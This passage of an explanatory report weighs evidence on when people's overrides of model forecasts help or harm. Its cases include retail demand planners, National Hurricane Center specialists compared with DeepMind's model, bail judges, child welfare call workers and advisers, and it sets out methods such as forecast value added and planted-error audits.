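People who could change the model's forecasts did better than people who could not, but every group had a higher average error than the model, whose error was about 80. Most of the benefit probably came from getting more people to use the model. If people who rejected the model did equally badly whether or not they could have changed its forecasts, the averages imply an error of about 180 for people who forecast without it and about 85 for those who used it with small changes. Those changes would have made the forecasts slightly worse.

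However, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its forecasts. Some people can evidently improve on a model's forecasts, but each participant made only 20 forecasts, so luck may explain part of their success.

Letting staff make small changes to forecasts may therefore help a company if they would otherwise ignore a good tool, but if they would have used it anyway, the changes may only make the forecasts worse. Managers can't tell which is happening from how often people use the tool or how much they like it. Even a tool's name can affect people's attitudes. The University of Arkansas' *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that calling a system "AI" changed how planners interpreted its performance.

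### A procedure for one forecast

A user with a few minutes to decide can work through these steps:

1. Look for a fault in the input data. If there is one, correct it and run the model again before changing anything else.
2. Name the fact that justifies an override, and check that it is true and that the model didn't already have it. If there is no such fact, keep the system forecast.
3. Estimate the effect from similar past events. If the software can do this from a flag, use the flag.
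4. Check whether the change would affect the decision. If the worry is really about the cost of a shortage, change the order and leave the forecast as it is.
5. Write down the reason, the size of the change and the evidence for it before the outcome is known, and keep the original forecast.

Software can help with several of these steps. In *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (2024), Niels van Hove, who works for a forecasting software company, suggests that a system should show what drove its forecast and prompt planners to reconsider changes that look unlikely to help. He also suggests that it record a reason code for each change, so planners can later see which reasons tend to be good.

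A code such as "competitor" is a start, but a sentence with numbers is more useful: "The rival across the road is shut all Thursday, according to a notice on its door. Its last two closures added 9 and 13 cartons, so I raised the forecast from 55 to 66." On Friday, the planner can check whether the rival closed and whether the closure added about 11 cartons, which a note like "55 felt low" would not allow.

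## Measuring whether overrides improved the forecasts

On Friday the planner can compare the final forecast with Thursday's sales, but one good result may be luck. To find out whether overrides help, a company has to score many of them, including those that made the forecast worse.

### Forecast value added

The software stores the system forecast and the final forecast, and someone adds the outcome after the event. For a single override:

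forecast value added = |system forecast − outcome| − |final forecast − outcome|

A positive number means that the override reduced the error. Here are three overrides by one planner:

| System forecast | Final forecast | Actual sales | System error | Final error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 160 | 60 | 10 | +50 |
| 100 | 105 | 98 | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| 200 | 230 | 205 | 5 | 25 | −20 |
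| Average | | | 22.3 | 14.0 | +8.3 |

The average error fell from 22.3 to 14.0 units, although two of the three overrides did harm. All of the gain came from the first override, and without it the average value added would be −12.5. The median error doubled, from 5 to 10. Reporting only the average would hide this, so a company should also report the median and the share of overrides that helped. Which measure matters most depends on the business. For example, a shop that would otherwise have run 60 units short may accept two smaller mistakes in exchange for avoiding that shortage.

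The bias changed too. The system forecasts were 21 units too low on average, and the final forecasts were 7.3 too high.

An override reduces the error only if it moves the forecast toward the outcome, and by less than twice the distance between the system forecast and the outcome. In the third row, sales were 5 units above the system forecast, so any increase of less than 10 would have helped. The planner was right to raise the forecast but added too much, at 30 units. In the second row, sales were below the system forecast, so no increase could have helped.

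Companies also need to state which forecasts an average covers. If planners change 5% of forecasts and reduce the error of each by 10 units, the average error over all forecasts falls by only half a unit.

The next step is to split the results by the size and direction of the change, the reason for it and the person who made it. If overrides for promotions usually fail to improve the forecast, the system may already account for promotions. If one planner's overrides usually improve it, that planner may have a good source of information that colleagues could use too. But the average from a small group of overrides can be misleading. If the gains from individual overrides have a standard deviation of 20 units and a true average of 2, a planner would need about 400 overrides before the standard error of the measured average fell to 1 unit, half the true gain.

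Rankings of planners need particular care, because one of them may handle milk and another may handle Christmas chocolate.

### Which forecasts users choose to change

Users override forecasts when the system seems wrong or when something unusual is coming, and these cases tend to be harder to forecast. Comparing the errors of overridden forecasts with those of untouched ones is therefore misleading.

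*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) shows the problem in records from 2003 to 2005 for three manufacturers with monthly forecasts and a retailer with weekly ones. The table gives the median error as a percentage of actual sales.

| Forecasts | System forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, untouched | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% |
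| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, untouched | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% |

A manager at one of the manufacturers who looked only at the final forecasts would see larger errors where planners had stepped in, and might conclude that they were doing harm. In fact those cases had larger errors to begin with, and the overrides reduced them. (The averages for the manufacturers give a different impression. The untouched forecasts had an average error of 60.5%, far above their median, so some of them must have been extremely wrong. Planners had missed some of the cases that most needed a change.)

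Forecast value added avoids this problem because it compares the tool's forecast and the user's override against the same sales. A company can score an override even after acting on it, since both forecasts are on file. But the result applies only to the kind of case that users chose to change, so it can't show whether they would do as well if a manager told them to review everything.

The method also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, which isn't true when a low forecast leads to an empty shelf. Field experiments such as those by Kesavan and colleagues and by Revilla and colleagues help with both problems, because researchers, not users, decide where people may intervene.

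### Demand planners with older statistical systems

The best-known evidence comes from the published version of the four-company study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009). It covered more than 60,000 forecasts, and overrides improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger overrides tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Overrides that raised the forecast were much less likely to help than those that lowered it.

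In the 2006 working paper, the retailer supplied 84% of the records, and its planners changed only 14% of forecasts in one product group and 8% in the other. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92%. That leaves somewhat more than 12,000 overrides among the 60,000 forecasts, so a single average over all of them would mostly reflect forecasts that nobody changed.

The working paper also shows that planners raised forecasts too far. Planners at the manufacturers were usually right to raise a forecast, because the system's forecasts for those products were about 10% too low at the median. But their increases were nearly twice as large as needed and left the forecasts about 9% too high. An override stops helping when it is twice as large as needed. At the retailer, the forecasts that planners raised had no median bias beforehand and were 39% too high afterward.

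Fildes and colleagues treated the size of a change as a rough sign of how reliable the planner's information was, and checked how often each kind of change went in the right direction:

| Type of change | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% | 36% |
| Large increase | 74% | 61% |
| Small decrease | 63% | 77% |
| Large decrease | 79% | 82% |

When the retailer's planners made small increases to forecasts, they were wrong more often than right. Timing could explain this, since a planner may foresee a real surge in demand but expect it a month too early. In that case, the next change should usually be right. At the manufacturers, however, a third of the changes that followed a wrong-direction change were also wrong, and for increases the figure was 43%.

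The retailer's staff often confused the forecast with the decision about how much to stock, so they added a safety margin to the forecast. This margin explains some of their apparent forecasting errors.

The system forecasts in this study came from simple statistical methods, mainly variants of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives the most weight to recent ones. These methods were not well tuned, and at the retailer, repeating the latest sales figure was more accurate than the system's forecast. Planners had plenty of room to improve the forecasts, so their gains are weak evidence that planners today can improve on a good AI forecast.

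*Forecast value added in demand planning* applies the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. These planners, too, were adjusting statistical forecasts. Their changes typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products, although results varied between datasets. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while decreases typically helped, particularly large ones.

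Planners make many changes that don't improve the forecast. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) names two common triggers, a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism. A large error is a good reason to check the input data for faults, but if last month's error was due to chance, changing this month's forecast in response will only add noise.

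### Demand planners with AI systems

The largest study of overrides to AI forecasts found that they did not improve the forecasts on average. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) used 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day. The data came from a large European grocery retailer and the company that supplied its AI system. The study used machine learning to identify when planners changed forecasts and when those changes helped. Price, freshness and discounts had the most to do with whether a planner changed a forecast.

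A retailer's planners changed about 5% of its forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million in a year, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the German university where two of the study's three researchers worked. Only half of these overrides improved the forecast. If each took 30 seconds, the planners spent about 12,500 hours on changes that left the forecasts no more accurate overall.

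Large increases, such as doubling the forecast, were more common than large decreases but often inaccurate. Planners also tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the system had already taken into account. When they knew something the system couldn't, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance that an override improved the forecast rose to more than 70%. This is the strongest support in the demand studies for limiting overrides to cases where planners have private information, because the comparison is between overrides by the same planners, at the same company, using the same AI system.

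The weakness of upward changes therefore appears with both old and new systems. It is usually attributed to optimism, which probably explains much of it, but two features of the measurements may exaggerate it. The 2006 study used percentage errors, which are larger when a forecast is too high than when it is too low by the same ratio. A forecast of 200 for sales of 100 is a 100% error, while a forecast of 100 for sales of 200 is a 50% error, although both miss by 100 units. Also, a shop that orders less after a downward change may sell out, which makes the lower forecast look right. A company can check for both effects by measuring errors in units and excluding days when the product was out of stock.

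Planners may also treat a forecast differently because it comes from AI. McKinley, Brau and Aloysius studied this in two laboratory experiments and with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing an older model with an AI system. In the laboratory, the label "AI" had no significant effect by itself, but people made larger changes to poor forecasts if they believed AI had produced them. The retailer's planners did the same, and they also made larger changes to AI forecasts in general.

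The field result is harder to interpret than the laboratory one because the retailer didn't assign the two systems at random, and the new one may have differed from the old in ways that would have led users to make larger changes whatever it was called. The study also concerns how much people change forecasts, not whether the changes help. Encouragingly, users made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, so they had evidently noticed the improvement.

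Rebekah Brau, one of the researchers, warns in the University of Arkansas summary that a new AI system can upset a planning process that people have adjusted over many years. A company that changes its system should therefore start a new record of forecast value added rather than rely on results from the old one.

### Why harmful overrides go unnoticed

Most companies could calculate all of this from data they already have, but many don't. Fildes and Goodwin's *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* cites a survey in which only 44% of forecasters claimed to review whether their changes had improved accuracy, while nearly 64% claimed to document their reasons. Researchers who looked inside companies found that many of the reasons were in unintelligible shorthand and that nobody had sorted them into categories.

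Fildes and Goodwin followed one pharmaceutical company for 15 years. Its managers believed they relied heavily on the advanced statistics in their forecasting software, but they produced most of their forecasts by overriding it. Overriding the software took a great deal of time and often made the forecasts worse. The practice lasted for many years before the company changed its software and process.

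Showing people the results of their overrides may not be enough to stop the harmful ones. The 2006 working paper cites a 1995 laboratory study in which participants kept making harmful changes even though a display showed that these reduced accuracy and cost them money. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on four case studies and a survey of 149 forecasters, recommends that organisations limit how often people adjust statistical forecasts.

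The records can also help correct overrides. In the 2006 study, Fildes and colleagues used the earlier part of each company's data to estimate how much weight to give the planners' changes, then tested several corrections on the later part. The table shows the average percentage error for forecasts that planners had raised.

| Method | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| System forecast | 32.3% | 30.3% |
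| Planners' final forecast | 42.5% | 47.7% |
| Every change cut in half | 38.1% | 38.5% |
| Changes reweighted from past results | 32.9% | 27.4% |
| No changes from the smaller half | 45.1% | 47.3% |

Blocking small changes barely helped the retailer and made the manufacturers' forecasts worse. Small changes are often wrong, but removing them brings little benefit because they can't do much damage. Reweighting worked far better. At the retailer it even beat the system forecast, which suggests that the planners' increases contained some useful information, although part of the gain may have come from correcting the system's own errors. For the manufacturers, ignoring the increases would have worked about as well as reweighting.

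### The National Hurricane Center in 2025

Hurricane forecasters score their forecasts much more thoroughly than most companies do. After each season, the NHC determines each storm's actual positions and strength and compares them with every forecast it made. Its specialists first used AI models in their daily work in the 2025 season, and Cangialosi and colleagues compared that season's official forecasts with the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble. The table gives the average Atlantic track error in nautical miles. HCCA is the NHC's own blend of several models, each corrected for its past biases.

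| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" is modest, since the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller between 24 and 72 hours. The two were nearly level at four days, and the official forecast was a little better at five days, though that comparison included only 59 forecasts.

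The comparison is fair to the specialists in that it scores guidance they could have used at the time. When a model's newest run arrives too late, the NHC shifts the previous one to match the storm's current position and strength. The table leaves out the first two storms of the season because DeepMind's forecasts weren't yet available.

In the eastern Pacific, the official track forecasts set NHC accuracy records at every lead time from one to five days. DeepMind's model still beat them from two days onwards, with errors 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five.

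The specialists did much better on intensity, the storm's maximum wind speed. These are the average errors in knots:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
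| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

By the NHC's figures, DeepMind beat the official intensity forecast in the Atlantic at three of eight forecast periods (36, 48 and 60 hours) and tied it at 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at all eight. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) says DeepMind did better at most forecast periods in the Atlantic, which these figures don't support.

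Information the model lacks may explain some of the specialists' advantage. Dan Brown, who heads the NHC's forecasting operations, says in an AFP report carried by The Straits Times that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Such data should help most with forecasts for the next few hours, and at 12 hours the specialists' intensity errors were about 14% smaller than DeepMind's in both oceans. This explanation is less convincing for the eastern Pacific at two and a half to three days, where the specialists' advantage was even larger.

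### Hurricanes Lowell and Isaias

The early results for 2026 look worse for the specialists. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, where HCCA did best.

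This 30% lead is better compared with the 2025 result for the Pacific than with the one for the Atlantic. The Atlantic had no hurricane until October 2026, while the Pacific had a record number, so most of the long-range forecasts in Franklin's sample probably came from the Pacific. DeepMind already led there by 22% at five days in 2025, while the official forecast narrowly won at that range in the Atlantic. The model's lead seems to have grown since then, but by much less than the Atlantic figures would suggest.

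Hurricane Lowell passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in early September. Over the last three days its track shifted well to the east, which put the islands at risk of a direct hit. DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the National Hurricane Center's official forecast or any other model. But the model's early forecasts jumped around, while the Center moved its own steadily eastward. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

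Both statements about Lowell can be true because the average error covers every forecast for every hour of the storm's life, while Franklin looked at successive forecasts for a single moment, Lowell's closest approach to Hawaii. That moment was what mattered to people deciding whether to prepare.

For Hurricane Isaias in October, the specialists hardly overrode DeepMind's model. They followed it and forecast a Category 2 hurricane before the storm had a name, according to KSL, and Isaias came ashore as a Category 2. Part of the specialists' skill was choosing which model to trust, and a measure that counts only departures from that model would not capture that skill.

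A single storm is weak evidence of how well either the forecasters or the model perform. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) describes how DeepMind's forecasts gave the NHC the confidence to predict, correctly, that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5 while it was still a Category 1. Wallace Hogsett of the NHC and a representative of Google DeepMind both cautioned that performance over a whole season matters more. Franklin's analysis ranked DeepMind's model first for the season, but the model's results varied from storm to storm.

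### Accuracy against consistency

The main defence of the official track forecast is that specialists give up some accuracy to keep it steady. Evacuations are expensive and hard to reverse. If a forecast moves the predicted landfall 60 miles east in the morning and 40 miles back in the afternoon, local officials may lose faith in it or evacuate the wrong town. So when a model's track shifts, specialists tend to move the official forecast part of the way and wait for the next run to confirm the change. In an NPR story carried by KJZZ, Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, says that human forecasters provide continuity, among other things.

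In a hypothetical example, a storm comes ashore 70 miles east of where a model first predicted. The table gives five successive forecasts of the landfall, measured in miles east of that first prediction.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average error | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 70 | 28 | 42.5 |
| Specialist | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 35 | 12.5 |
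| Average of the model's last two runs | 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 75 | 33 | 18.8 |

The specialist's forecasts are on average 7 miles less accurate than the model's, but they change far less, and many emergency managers would accept that trade. The last row weakens the case for a human, though, because a simple program that averages the model's last two runs achieves most of the steadiness and is only 5 miles less accurate than the model.

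The specialist's forecasts also all move east. If a forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows, nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. Several small steps in the same direction suggest that the forecaster is lagging behind the evidence, which leaves people further east less time to prepare.

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the error and consistency of Atlantic forecasts from 2023 to 2025, at about four and five days ahead. The official forecasts, made by specialists, were more accurate and more consistent than the American, European and British physics-based models and the HCCA blend. Another blend, TVCA, was as accurate as the official forecasts but changed more between runs.

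That comparison doesn't include DeepMind's model, the only one in the NHC's 2025 Atlantic table that beat the official track forecast over the first three days. The evidence on the model's consistency comes from single storms and is mixed. It was erratic during Lowell. During Isaias, the physics-based models wavered, and Brennan cited the AI models' greater consistency as a reason to rely on them. Brown's remark that models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next was about individual models in general.

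The defence is therefore plausible but unproven for DeepMind's model, the most important comparison. If caution explains the whole gap in the 2025 Atlantic season, it added about 15 nautical miles to the NHC's three-day forecast error. To test this, the NHC could measure how much its own forecasts and DeepMind's changed from one to the next over all the storms of 2025 and 2026, then smooth DeepMind's until they were as steady as the official ones and compare the errors. If the smoothed forecasts were still more accurate, consistency would not justify the difference.

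### Choosing a baseline for a blended forecast

The gap between the official forecast and DeepMind's doesn't measure the forecast value added by the specialists' overrides, because the official forecast already draws on DeepMind's to a degree that varies from storm to storm. A demand planner starts from one system forecast and changes it, whereas a hurricane specialist weighs a dozen or more models against live observations and writes a forecast that may match none of them.

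Comparing the official forecast with the season's best model also relies on hindsight. In June 2025, nobody knew that a model in its first season would be the most accurate, so an agency that had committed to following one model might well have picked another. The American physics-based model, long a favourite of forecasters, had an average five-day error of 362 nautical miles in the Atlantic that year, more than twice that of the official forecast.

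A fairer baseline is the forecast that the NHC could have published automatically, and HCCA is a good candidate. Against this baseline, the specialists added value at most lead times. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official track errors were about 6% smaller than HCCA's at two days and 7% smaller at three, but 4% larger at five. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was slightly worse than HCCA up to a day and a half ahead and better after that, by about 8% at five days.

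Some of that value may have come from DeepMind's model. The specialists could see its forecasts in 2025, but the NHC only began adding it to some of its blends in 2026. Specialists who leaned towards it could beat a blend that left it out, even if they had no other information that the blend lacked. Recognising a good new model early is a useful skill, but the advantage will shrink as more blends include the model.

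The skill scores in the NHC's annual report can't show how much of the skill comes from the forecasters and how much from their models, because they compare the official forecast with a very simple model. Cangialosi and colleagues acknowledge that some people have recommended a blend of models as the baseline instead, particularly for judging forecasters. They defend the simple model as a guide to how hard a season was to forecast. Between 1990 and 2009, its errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors for one-day forecasts, although only 23% for five-day forecasts. The simple model is therefore suitable for comparing seasons.

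The NHC could measure the specialists' contribution directly if its software saved a proposed blend before each official forecast. After the specialist changed the blend or left it alone, the NHC would calculate forecast value added as a retailer does.

### Where planners and hurricane forecasters differ

In both fields, experts can improve a good system's forecasts less, and they do so mostly by using information the system lacks. The grocery planners improved forecasts when they knew about a local event, and the hurricane specialists have done best on intensity, where live observations of the storm should help. Experts in both fields also lose accuracy when they have aims besides accuracy. The retailer's staff raised forecasts to avoid empty shelves, and the NHC holds its forecasts steady for the sake of evacuations.

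However, the specialists beat their own best blend at most lead times, while the grocery planners did about as well as their system. The two groups work in very different conditions. A specialist gives several forecasts a day for one or two storms, compares many models and sees the outcome within five days. A planner may have thousands of products, one system forecast for each, and no report on how last month's changes turned out.

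The two kinds of evidence also have opposite weaknesses. Demand data contain a clear system forecast for every case, but planners choose which forecasts to change. The NHC writes an official forecast for every storm every six hours, so its specialists can't avoid the difficult cases. But there is no single system forecast to measure their changes against.

The errors also differ in direction. Planners tend to forecast too high, particularly when they raise a forecast. The official intensity forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 had little bias up to three days ahead and were about 9 knots too low at five days. A rule of distrusting every upward change might suit the grocery retailer, but it would be dangerous in a hurricane office, where the most serious mistake is to miss a storm that suddenly strengthens.

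## Whether users have a real power to override

A hurricane specialist who distrusts a model can write a different forecast, and the public receives the specialist's version. People who work with predictions about individuals often have less freedom. Their job description may give them the final decision, but their workload, software or manager may leave them little choice but to follow the prediction.

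A real power to override depends on six conditions. An outsider, such as an auditor or a journalist, can look for signs that one of them is missing:

| Condition | What the user needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to examine the case | Staff close cases faster than anyone could read the file |
| Information | The facts behind the score, and facts the model lacks | The user sees a score but can't open the records behind it |
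| Competence | Training in the decision itself and in how the tool fails | Staff can't name any type of case in which the tool does badly |
| Authority | Permission to decide against the score | Rejecting a score takes a form and a signature, while accepting it takes one click |
| No penalty | Pay and job security that don't depend on agreeing | Managers set targets for staying close to the tool's predictions |
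| Effect | A decision that changes what happens | Results follow the score even where users recorded their disagreement |

These signs justify a closer look but aren't proof. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* cites a ProPublica review that found doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months in a process that used AI. The figure suggests the doctors had too little time, but an auditor would need to know how many hours they spent on those claims.

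Penalties for overriding an algorithm can also come from outside the organisation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied US bail judges, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The election seems to have made disagreeing with the algorithm riskier for judges without improving their decisions.

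Following a recommendation can also protect a user from blame. The economist Albright compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive algorithmic recommendations. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One likely reason is that a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice gets less of the blame if the release goes wrong. A judge with full legal authority to override a recommendation may therefore follow it without finding it convincing.

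### Automation bias

Users who are free to override a tool may still not notice when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it, as when a call worker dismisses a worrying call because the score is low. In an error of commission, the user acts on a wrong output, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient's records show is unnecessary.

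Earlier studies link automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure, and suggest that people are less prone to it when they have to answer for their decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

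Automation bias and a lack of authority look the same in an organisation's records, because the wrong score stands in both cases. Training may help users who overlook errors, but it will not help users who see the errors and have no permission to act.

### What an override rate can show

Managers often cite a low override rate as evidence that a tool works well. Suppose users in two offices each handle 1,000 forecasts and override 20, or 2%.

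| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong system forecasts | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong forecasts that users corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong forecasts that remained | 0 | 180 |

A low override rate doesn't show whether users have a real power to override. The model could be good and its users alert, or the model could be poor and its users approving forecasts with little or no checking. A higher rate wouldn't settle the question either, since users may be changing forecasts that were right.

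How often users override a tool may also depend on how an organisation introduces it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, set out three mathematical models of how this could happen. In the first, people follow a tool more often when they see its output in a larger share of their cases. In the second, they follow it less often when it labels many cases as high risk, because they can act on only so many. In the third, they follow it less often after seeing it make mistakes. The models are hypotheses drawn from psychology rather than measurements. If the first model is right, a trial that shows scores in half of all cases will overstate how often users override the tool once every case has a score.

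### Planting known errors

A more direct test is to insert errors deliberately and count how many of them users correct. Suppose an auditor plants 50 wrong forecasts in each office. Users in Office A correct 45 (90%) and users in Office B correct 5 (10%), even though the two offices had the same override rate. With only 50 errors, the true figure for Office B could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, which is still far below Office A's.

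The auditor also has to count how often users change correct forecasts. A user who rejected every forecast would catch all 50 errors but be useless as a check.

Users must be able to find the planted errors with the information they have at work. An auditor might change a patient's age from 47 to 74, or set a family's number of past referrals to zero. The errors should vary in size and direction, because a user who notices an absurd score may miss one that is moderately wrong. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, so the result probably overestimates their everyday vigilance.

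Planted errors can also show which of the six conditions is missing. If users never open the records behind a planted error, they may lack time or access, or they may trust the tool too much. If they write down that the score is wrong but the decision still follows the score, they more likely lack authority or fear a penalty.

The main objection to testing users with false scores is that a false score could harm a real person. Lee and colleagues consider it unethical to knowingly show decision-makers a less favourable score for some applicants. An organisation can avoid this by using false scores only on closed cases mixed in with current ones, or by correcting the score before any decision takes effect. Airport security has long used a similar method. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

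### Call workers with miscalculated risk scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally created something close to a planted-error test. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that estimates each child's chance of removal from home and of another call to the hotline. It shows the highest risk score for any child in the case, on a scale from 1 to 20. If any child's score for removal is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

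Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores, then studied 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the workers had a choice.

The workers clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among those with a correct removal score of at least 18. However, they didn't follow it blindly:

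| Cases after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |
| All cases that needed approval to close | 66% |
| Cases that needed approval only because of a wrong score | 57% |

The investigators' findings support the workers' choices. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

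This is good evidence that people can catch a tool's errors in real work, but it has limits. Most of the scores were only slightly wrong. Workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low than ones that were too high, except at the top of the scale. A "correct" score here is what the model would have produced from the right inputs, and that score may still have been a poor guide to the child's safety.

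De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some likely reasons the workers did so well, though the study can't confirm them. The workers heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still held the right information when the tool read a zero instead. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who have always done the job with a score on the screen may not do as well.

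### Judges who overrode a pretrial algorithm

Judges have far more authority than call workers, but most judges in the largest study of this kind used it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

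By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. This makes their decisions easier to score than most. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so a judge's decision to detain someone against the algorithm's advice can never be shown to be wrong.

The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is unknown. Angelova and colleagues calculated this share under two extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have behaved well and that every one would have offended. The two assumptions give a range from 0% to 98%, which is too wide to be useful.

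Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the court's practice of assigning judges to cases almost at random within each shift. The judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of a group see misconduct rates of 11%, 12% and 13% among those they release. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group, including the people whom some judges detained. The researchers made such estimates for defendants below each of several risk scores to work out how much misconduct to expect if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release.

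They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise a judge could look skilled simply by detaining more people.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which cases to override.

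The better judges had no more experience than the rest, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, detaining more low-risk people in unrelated cases.

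The estimates assume that the line was extended correctly and that judges pursued only the aim the law allows. Other ways of drawing the line and narrower definitions of misconduct, such as new violent crime alone, gave similar results, so the estimates don't seem to depend much on either assumption. The working conditions may matter more. The judges had the authority to override, but little time or information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything.

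The figures for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably, so they don't support a rule that lets only those judges override the algorithm.

### Advisers and admissions readers

University advisers have more time with each person. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Georgia State University in which 520 students received intensive advising, supported by a tool that predicted academic risk, and 517 received the usual advising. After four years, the first group's grades averaged 0.16 points higher.

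Schechtman and colleagues used records of 5,269 meetings to find out what the advisers themselves contributed. Advisers had logged their actions in these records, such as telling a student to see an instructor. The researchers adapted a test that Alur and colleagues had used on doctors' decisions to check whether students who looked the same in the university's data had different results depending on the action they received. Five types of action passed this test, and they made up about two thirds of all the actions advisers took. The advisers' notes often mentioned money troubles, career plans or personal problems.

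The researchers concluded only that advisers "plausibly" targeted these actions using outside knowledge. An action could pass the test because it changed students' results, because advisers chose the right students for it, or both, and the records can't separate these explanations. The researchers also had no access to the risk predictions the advisers had seen, so they couldn't count how often advisers disagreed with the tool. Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions where the programme had a significant positive effect.

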